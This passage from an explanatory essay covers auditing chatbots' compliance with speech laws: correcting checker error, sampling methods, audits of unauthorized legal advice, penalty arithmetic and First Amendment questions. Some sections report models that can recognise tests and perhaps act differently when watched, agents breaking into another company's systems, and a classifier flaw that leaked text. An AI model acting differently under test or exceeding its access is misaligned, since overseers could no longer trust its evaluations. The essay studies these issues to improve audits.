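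Kaur found this confusion between questions and answers in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four *prompts* had produced a harmful answer. Readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 *answers* was harmful, although that share is closer to what users experience.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose that the law bans implying that the chatbot is a doctor. A text search no longer works, so the auditor uses a language model to classify the replies. If b is the true violation rate, s the checker's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, the share of replies it flags is

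r = b · s + (1 − b) · f

Solving for b gives the corrected rate:

b = (r − f) / (s − f)

If the checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, and it flags 2% of replies, the true breach rate is (2% − 1.5%) / (90% − 1.5%), or about 0.56%. Out of 10,000 replies, the checker has flagged 200, of which about 51 are breaches, and has missed another five or six breaches.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The paper estimates s and f by comparing the checker's verdicts with human labels, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. That uncertainty can be large. If people have labeled 1,000 harmless replies and the checker wrongly flagged 15 of them, its real false positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.75% to 2.25%. The corrected violation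 rate could then be from zero to 1.4%.

The table shows what happens with ten times as many labels. It assumes that the auditor knows everything except the false positive rate exactly.

| True violation rate | Replies flagged per 100,000 | Likely range of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,925 | 4.7% to 5.3% |
| 1% | 2,385 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,589 | 0 to 0.37% |
| 0.01% | 1,509 | 0 to 0.28% |
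| 0 | 1,500 | 0 to 0.27% |

The estimate is good when 5% of replies break the rule, but useless when only one in 10,000 does, because the service then gets almost the same number of flags as one that never breaks the rule. At that rate, the estimate may be 28 times too high. People would have to label about seven million harmless replies to narrow the range to 0.01 percentage points either way. Running the same checker repeatedly is no substitute, since *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

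When breaches are rare, it is better to have people read every reply the checker flags. Suppose a million replies contain 100 breaches, and the checker flags 90 of them along with about 15,000 harmless replies. Reading all the flagged replies takes about 126 hours at 30 seconds each, but it removes the false positives. Dividing the 90 confirmed breaches by the checker's 90% sensitivity then gives the correct total of 100.

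This estimate depends heavily on the checker's sensitivity. If the checker catches only 20% of breaches, the same 90 confirmed cases imply a total of 450 breaches. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge of live customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and notes that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge sets no limit on the true rate. The auditor therefore needs people to read a random sample of the replies that the checker passed.

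In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a trial of AI sales agents, human auditors read a random sample of 2,000 conversations from each of two AI agents. They also read every conversation that an automatic monitor had flagged or a visitor had complained about. The auditors did not know which agent had produced each conversation.

### Where to get the replies

An auditor can send test prompts to the model, use the app as an ordinary customer would (mystery shopping), sample the operator's logs, or inspect the code that enforces the rule.

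| Method | Access it needs | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts through the API | An API account | Thousands of replies, with the same questions after every update | The app's own prompt, filters and notices, and what real users ask |
| Mystery shopping | Ordinary user accounts | Captures what appears on the screen | Rare breaches, because samples are small |
| Production logs | The operator's cooperation or a legal order, with protection for users' privacy | Measures the rate in real use | Changes made after logging, and chats the operator has deleted |
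| Inspection of the code | Source code, word lists and settings | Can establish that a block covers every reply | Whether users get the same code, and most breaches of semantic rules |

An auditor can make test prompts more realistic by having software play the user. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played people with various mental health problems in conversations of up to ten turns with nine models. These conversations ran through an API, so the results may not apply to the companies' apps. OpenAI's name filter, for instance, worked in ChatGPT but not in the API. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* instead examined how the most visited companion and general-purpose chatbots responded to teenagers' health crises.

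When the law bans an exact phrase, inspecting the code can give a stronger result than testing any sample of replies. If every reply passes through a filter that correctly blocks "as your doctor", the violation rate is zero. But the auditor must look for ways around the filter, such as the bug that let 128 more tokens through after Anthropic's classifier had flagged an answer. The auditor must also check the generated text, not just the documentation. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a marketing system whose documentation acknowledged that it generated text, but the text lacked the machine-readable mark that the EU's AI Act requires.

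In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model's internal state they received. More queries and larger auditors helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups on average. Internal access mattered most for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's response to a different input.

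A violation rate is an average over replies, so an auditor who trusts the operator probably learns more from extra replies than from access to the model's weights. An auditor who suspects cheating needs deeper access, which companies resist because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues describe how little access investigators got after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

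### What real audits have found

Published audits of chatbots against a specific law are still rare. The most detailed one, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), concerns the unlicensed practice of law. US states generally let anyone give general legal information, but only licensed lawyers may apply the law to a person's own situation. Escher, Elliott and colleagues collected 65 court cases about people who had broken this rule, in areas such as immigration and foreclosure. They turned each case into a first-person story with three requests for help and wrote grading criteria based on the judge's reasoning.

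One study tested 23 models three times each, with and without naming the user's state. A language model graded the 26,910 answers and classified 58.4% as unauthorized practice of law. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek's R1. Because the study deliberately requested forbidden help, these figures don't show how often chatbots give legal advice in ordinary use.

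Two of the researchers labeled 102 answers to test the grader. Their agreement with each other was 0.78, and the grader's agreement with them was 0.62 and 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grader's mistakes matter much less here than they would if breaches were rare. If it misjudged 15% of compliant and noncompliant answers alike, the corrected rate would be 62%, which supports the same conclusion.

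It is less certain that the law applies at all. In a pending case, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" and therefore can't practice law. If courts accept this, the audit would still measure what chatbots do but could not count any of it as a violation.

An audit that asks only one question per conversation can make models look more cautious than they are. In this audit, 22 of the 23 models were less likely to recommend a lawyer or legal aid organization in their second answer than in their first, typically by 12.6 percentage points.

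Notices are far easier to audit. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked its own chatbot against the AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. It found a telling product name, a familiar AI icon and an introductory message, and it decided that these were enough. The check and the paperwork took about two hours. A company may judge its own notice generously, but an outsider could easily repeat the check by opening the chatbot. (The persona audits that tested whether models admit to being AI, such as *RealityTest*, did not test compliance with a particular statute.)

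Labels on social media have a worse record, because platforms rely largely on the people who post AI content to declare it. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), earlier audits suggest that labels appeared on at most about half of AI-generated posts.

Regulators can also miss breaches. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticized its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The auditors also tested the complaint process, and only three of their 12 calls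 reached the right place. When a regulator finds few violations, the reason may therefore be poor inspection more than good compliance.

### When the audited system isn't the one people use

An accurate audit can become out of date as soon as a new model is released. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 gave forbidden legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped its guidance against giving legal advice, which may explain the increase, though the models also differ in other ways.

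Detecting a smaller change takes a large sample. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,700 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. Asking both versions the same questions reduces this number, because differences between questions then partly cancel out. For a banned phrase, the operator can avoid sampling by searching every reply for it and watching for an increase.

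The audited model may also differ from the one users get that same day. An operator that rents a model sees only the text it produces, so the provider could secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Suppose the audited model never writes a banned phrase, but a substitute that handles 10% of requests writes it once in 100 replies. Users would then see one breach in 1,000 replies on average, while an audit of the named model would find none.

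According to *API-TAIL* (2026), no single reply reveals that another model has been substituted for the named one, so its method examines many replies. It scores each reply by how unlikely the named model would have been to write it. Legitimate changes in settings shift the scores of the whole batch, while a substitute model adds individual replies that remain unlikely at every temperature. Auditors can avoid some of this analysis by sampling replies that users actually received.

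A model may be able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment showing that a model can be trained to do so. It also cites a 2026 study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Still, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. For a banned phrase, the risk is probably small if the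 test questions look like ordinary ones about headaches, but a long series of variations on "Are you human?" is much easier to recognize as a test.

A company has a clearer motive to cheat than a model does. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could detect known test questions and answer them with a better model. Auditors can look for this by comparing replies to announced tests with a random sample of replies to real users who asked similar questions. If 3,000 test replies contain no breaches and 3,000 real ones contain 12, the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the true rates were equal, all 12 breaches would fall in the real sample in only about one in 4,000 audits that found 12.

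That comparison fails if the company has edited the logs. The auditor can check them by opening a few hundred ordinary accounts without telling the company, saving the conversations as they appear on the screen, and then looking for them in the logs. If any are missing or different, the auditor shouldn't rely on the rest of the logs.

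## What the cases imply for drafting a law

The cases support exact requirements for notices, product names and records, and a duty of reasonable care for the meaning of what a chatbot writes. Even careful operators will break a law that requires the meaning to be acceptable every time, and operators can often obey a ban on particular words without preventing the harm.

The table compares the cases. Its ratings are judgments, and the last column covers harmless text that enforcement blocks or discourages.

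| Case | What it regulates | Place of enforcement | Guarantee or tendency | Evasion | Proof of a breach | Harm to permitted speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's dropped pronoun clause | "I", "my" and "me" for the chatbot | Prompt, training | Tendency | Easy ("this assistant") | Needs context | High |
| New York's signed law | Implied relationships, opinions, flattery | Prompt, training, classifier | Tendency | Easy, by hinting | Often disputable | High |
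| California's medical titles | Titles and implied licenses | Word filter, classifier | Guarantee for listed titles only | Easy, by describing a career | Easy for titles in the chatbot's name | Low |
| Washington's notice | A displayed sentence | Interface | Guarantee | Hard, though the model can contradict it | Easy, from code and logs | Almost none |
| Washington's ban on claiming to be human | Claims and implications | Prompt, training, classifier | Tendency | Moderate | Needs context | Moderate, in role-play |
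| OpenAI's goblins | Overused words | Training, prompt | Tendency | Easy in Codex, by deleting the prompt | Easy to count | Low |
| ChatGPT's blocked names | Six names | Output filter | Guarantee within the app | Easy, by describing the person | Easy | High |
| Song lyrics | Copies and near-copies | Output filter, training | Guarantee for exact runs of words | Moderate, by changing words | Easy with the original text | Moderate |
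| China's standard | 31 risks | Training, keyword filters | Tendency, with a pass mark | Moderate, by using substitute words | Needs samples and graders | High for political facts |

Only Washington's notice combines a guarantee with easy proof and little harm to other speech.

### Three premises against word bans

The argument that word bans are a poor way to regulate chatbots has three premises:

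1. Surface-level rules are easy to check.
2. A rule that is easy to check is easy to satisfy without serving its purpose.
3. Semantic rules follow the purpose, but no operator can meet them every time.

If all three are true, a legislature must choose between a law that operators can always obey and one that prevents the harm.

Surface-level rules are easy to check almost by definition, but fewer rules are surface-level than it seems. New York's pronoun clause named three words, and someone still had to work out whom "I" referred to. A drafter could test a clause by having two programmers write separate checkers for it. If the checkers give different results on ordinary replies, the clause needs a clearer definition or isn't a surface-level rule.

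Operators can more easily satisfy a rule without serving its purpose when the restricted words are only loosely tied to the harm. They can easily do this with a rule about pronouns, but mostly can't with rules about song lyrics, where the law protects the wording itself, or "M.D.", which is misleading in itself.

The last premise contains two claims. The claim that operators can't always comply is well supported, since no method in these cases guarantees compliance. It is less clear that rules about meaning follow the law's purpose, because they can be as badly targeted as rules about words. New York's flattery clause, for example, may cover a tutor's "Great answer!"

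People who favor bright lines accept that such rules miss some harm, but argue that companies can find out in advance what a clear rule requires and that courts can apply it the same way to everyone. The Reason Foundation adds that undefined terms such as "suggestive dialogue" encourage companies to restrict harmless conversations too. It considers an AI notice and a protocol for suicidal users "far more concrete" than limits on tone.

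This reply is convincing for things the operator does itself, such as displaying a notice, keeping a log or running a test, but much weaker for sentences the model generates. A complete ban on "I" would have been clear but far too broad.

### When to decide in advance

Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* offers a way to choose. In Kaplow's terms, a rule settles what is allowed before people act, as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour does. A standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", leaves part of that decision to a court afterwards. Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more each time a company seeks advice or a court decides a case. If writing the rule costs R more, and each use of the standard costs c more, the rule is cheaper after

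n = R / c

uses. Suppose a detailed rule costs an extra $3 million to prepare and each use of the standard costs an extra $30,000 in legal work. The rule is then cheaper after 100 uses.

A law should have a rule for situations that recur constantly. Users ask chatbots "Are you human?" every day, so a legislature can decide once what the answer must include. But chatbots can imply affection in countless ways, each of them rare, so describing them all in advance would waste effort.

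Kaplow also argues that rules need not be cruder than standards, because a rule can be as detailed as its drafter likes. This is true of rules that people apply, but with chatbots, added detail can make a rule impossible to check by program. For example, exempting an "I" that refers to the user makes a pronoun ban fairer, but a text search can no longer enforce it.

### Four standards of liability

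Suppose a companion app sends children a million replies a day, and ten of those replies imply that the chatbot is human. The operator tests the app every month and fixes the failures it finds. Whether the operator has broken the law depends heavily on the standard of liability.

| Standard | What the state must prove | Likely result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | One forbidden reply | Ten breaches a day | Careful operators break the law too |
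| "Reasonable measures" | The operator did too little | Probably no breach | Operators can't be sure how much is enough |
| Pass mark of 99.9% on a test | A score below the mark | Probably no breach | Operators can train for the test |
| Foreseeably "capable of" harm | The operator could foresee that the chatbot can produce such a reply | Probably a breach as soon as it offers the app | Almost every model is capable of it |

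The last standard comes from Connecticut. As Tobey and colleagues describe it, the state forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Investigators could prove this by testing the app themselves, without reading private chats or waiting for a child to be hurt. The standard also encourages companies to look for problems before release.

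Taken literally, "capable of" is stricter than a flat ban, because an operator can break the law before its chatbot gives a forbidden reply. An operator that tests thoroughly will also learn what its chatbot can do, which makes the harm easier to foresee. A court could avoid this result by reading "capable of" as "reasonably likely to, in ordinary use".

*State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, by the law firm Wiley, gives a milder account, describing a ban on chatbots that fall short of industry standards for preventing manipulative techniques. An operator could then defend itself by pointing to its competitors, so the ban would work well only if some of them are careful.

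A pass mark gives the most certainty, but it is weak evidence about failures outside the test. China reduces this problem by also requiring providers to correct illegal content they discover later. Under a "reasonable measures" standard, both the test score and the operator's response to known failures can count as evidence. This standard therefore seems the best of the four for rules about meaning, provided that someone defines what counts as reasonable.

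### What $25,000 per violation adds up to

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) sets a maximum of $25,000 per violation but doesn't define "violation". If each forbidden reply counts,

maximum penalty = replies × violation rate × $25,000

At a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, a service that sends a million replies a day and breaks the rule in one of every 100,000 could owe $250,000 a day. That is about $91 million a year, or 25 cents per reply. A service that charges $10 a month and sends each subscriber 1,000 replies a month earns one cent per reply. The maximum penalty would exceed its revenue unless its violation rate fell to one in 2.5 million.

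The total depends heavily on what a court counts. The table assumes that the year's 3,650 forbidden replies reached 1,000 children. Its last row applies the penalty in New York's older companion law, which is up to $15,000 per day according to Wiley.

| What counts as a violation | Violations in a year | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each forbidden reply | 3,650 | $91.25 million |
| Each child | 1,000 | $25 million |
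| Each of the law's twelve unsafe features | 12 at most | $300,000 |
| Each day, under the older law | 365 | $5.5 million |

A drafter could remove this 300-fold uncertainty by defining one term. Counting days is simple, but once an operator has broken the rule, it gains nothing by preventing further breaches that day. Counting affected children follows the harm more closely, but the operator needs records.

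These totals are maximums, and the attorney general "may" sue but doesn't have to. If the state sought penalties for only one forbidden reply in 1,000, the first total would fall from $91.25 million to $91,250. This discretion makes a strict law workable, because officials can ignore isolated errors and pursue companies that don't try to comply. Besides imposing penalties, a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

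Enforcement discretion gives operators little to plan around. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told businesses that enforcement of the state's new chatbot law would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this statement defines neither term and doesn't bind future decisions (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser was running for governor at the time, so a successor might enforce the law differently. Discretion also lets an official go easy on friendly companies and pursue critical ones, which is especially worrying in a law about speech.

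### Vagueness and Colorado's draft rules

CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, opposed the January version of New York's bill partly because companies couldn't determine in advance whether they complied. It argued that nobody could objectively decide when a chatbot simulates "an interpersonal relationship". It also warned that the ban on encouraging users "to self-isolate" could cover basic public health warnings.

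That ban remains in the signed law. Its wording covers telling a child with measles to stay home, although a court would probably read it together with the neighboring bans on encouraging secrecy and discouraging professional help. CCIA's general point is stronger, because New York's law combines vague terms with a ban that isn't limited to requiring reasonable care. Companies already have vague duties, such as the duty not to be negligent, but those usually have that limit.

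The Reason Foundation proposed a legal defense for operators in Washington that disclose that their chatbot is AI and adopt protocols for suicidal users and for preventing the chatbot from claiming to be human. This would make compliance more predictable. But the suggested amendment only requires operators to take reasonable steps to "adopt" the protocols, so an operator might qualify with protocols that rarely work. A better version would require test evidence that the protocols work.

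Colorado has tried to use regulation to clarify vague terms in its Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act doesn't require any rules, but according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office thought rules would help make companies' obligations clear. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published as a draft in August, would clarify several terms.

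| Term or duty in the act | What the August draft adds |
|---|---|
| A clear notice for minors | Always visible on screen, at least as large as any other text, in the language of the conversation |
| "Continuous" interaction | Continues through temporary pauses and across chat threads and chatbot profiles |
| "Reasonable measures" against simulated emotional dependence | Regular tests with realistic scenarios involving minors, checks after updates, monitoring, prompt repairs |
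| "Technically feasible measures" against sexual content | Comparison with safeguards elsewhere in the industry, and the option of not releasing the chatbot |
| No false claims of professional services | Controls on chatbot names such as "therapist" or "doctor" where they would mislead a reasonable user |

The notice requirements are mostly surface-level rules that a designer can follow exactly. The provision on names sensibly targets short, fixed text that an operator can review before anyone sees it. The definition of "continuous" is less successful because it doesn't say how long a temporary pause can last. The draft also mistakenly required a report covering all of 2027 by July 1, 2027.

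For "reasonable measures", the draft lists the factors the department will consider and specifies what operators should test, such as whether the chatbot suggests it is human, asks a child to keep secrets or uses guilt to prolong a conversation. It doesn't set how many failures are too many. An operator could run weak tests every month and still have a record of regular testing, so operators can satisfy a procedural duty without serving its purpose, just as they can with a word ban.

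The department issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, but no final version appears to have followed by early December. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after final publication, or a formal opportunity to correct violations. Other business groups also wanted more time, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported, while the privacy group EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Some parents object to the act itself because they consider "reasonable" and "technically feasible" measures too weak, according to *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026). A "reasonable measures" clause alone leaves much to the company's discretion, which is a good reason to specify the tests.

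### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to ban speech or compel it, but courts haven't settled whether it protects what a chatbot writes. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned the death of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the court let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. But it declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The case then settled, as Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, notes. A Georgia state court had suggested in another case that such output could be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*

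*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) gives two reasons for protecting chatbot output: Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. The digital rights group EFF warns that without protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. This concern is serious, and China's political categories show what such a ban can look like.

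States can answer that a law may regulate a product's design even if the product's output is words. In August 2026 a judge refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds, reasoning that personalized feeds for minors reflect users' own interests and aren't protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The comparison is limited because a feed arranges other people's posts, while a chatbot writes new sentences.

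If courts protect chatbot output, New York's opinion clause looks especially vulnerable. It covers a chatbot's views on any subject, so a court may find it much broader than protecting children requires. A ban on sincerely claiming to be human is easier to defend because it targets a specific deception. Vague wording is also riskier in a law that restricts protected speech, because speakers who can't tell what is banned may avoid lawful speech. A court may therefore strike down a law for banning whole categories of words or for banning a vaguely defined kind of meaning.

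Required notices raise the separate problem of compelled speech. The free speech group FIRE has criticized New York's required reminders that a chatbot is AI. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision on advertising, governments have more freedom to require factual and uncontroversial information about a product. "This chatbot is AI" seems to fit that description. A statement that companion chatbots damage children's mental health would be easier to challenge.

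Two pending cases may clarify what states can require. xAI challenged a California law requiring AI developers to disclose information about their training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win, and xAI appealed. In November the trade group NetChoice sued New York over mandatory warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the warnings as forcing websites to speak for the state. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice pointed to a similar Colorado measure that a court had blocked. Neither case concerns a chatbot's wording, and no court appears to have ruled on New York's new chatbot law.

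Companies that want to block a law before it takes effect may have to sue quickly. In September a judge refused to halt Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized the judge for counting xAI's delay of almost three months against the company. New York's short lead time leaves little room for such a delay.

### Drafting choices

Each duty should fall on a company that can carry it out, which is difficult to arrange when the operator rents its model from a developer. A law could keep the main duty on the operator and require the developer to announce model changes in advance, so that the operator can test the new version before users get it. New York's signed law bars operators from using their terms of service to shift liability to users.

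**Quotation and fiction.** A ban should cover what the chatbot states or implies *about itself*. It should expressly allow quotations, drafts for the user and fiction the user requested. New York's signed law instead covers a chatbot that plays a fictional human. A law that exempts role-play could still require the chatbot to step out of character when a user sincerely asks whether it is human. Applying these exceptions requires judgment, so they belong with a duty to take "reasonable measures" rather than a flat ban.

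Colorado's draft requires the notice in the language of the conversation or the user's account settings. A list of banned titles needs to cover the same languages, and operators should test their chatbots in every language they advertise.

The law, or a regulation that is easier to update, should define a test by specifying the types of conversation, their length, who grades them and how many failures are acceptable. It should set a separate failure limit for each kind of harm, which China's standard doesn't do. Some test conversations should remain secret so that companies can't train models on them. Levy reports that California now requires independent audits of chatbots' risks to children, and an auditor could keep the secret conversations.

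Operators need to log notices, model versions, filter settings and a sample of conversations. The law should state how long they may keep private chats and who may read them. It should also make clear that an audit doesn't violate limits on using personal information, such as New York's twelve-hour rule. Companies may hesitate to keep detailed logs because the music publishers used Anthropic's guardrail notices against the company. A legislature could reduce that fear by not treating a detected failure as proof of wrongdoing if the operator corrects it promptly.

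**Time to correct.** CCIA asked New York for a right to cure, meaning time to fix a violation before the state can sue, but the signed law includes none. The Chamber wants Colorado to penalize "systemic or uncorrected" failures but not "isolated errors". That distinction needs a numerical threshold, because even a very rare error recurs daily on a large service. Deadlines should depend on the repair, with more time for retraining a model than for adding a missing notice, and perhaps a temporary filter in the meantime. There should be no grace period for encouraging self-harm or for failures the operator knew about and ignored.
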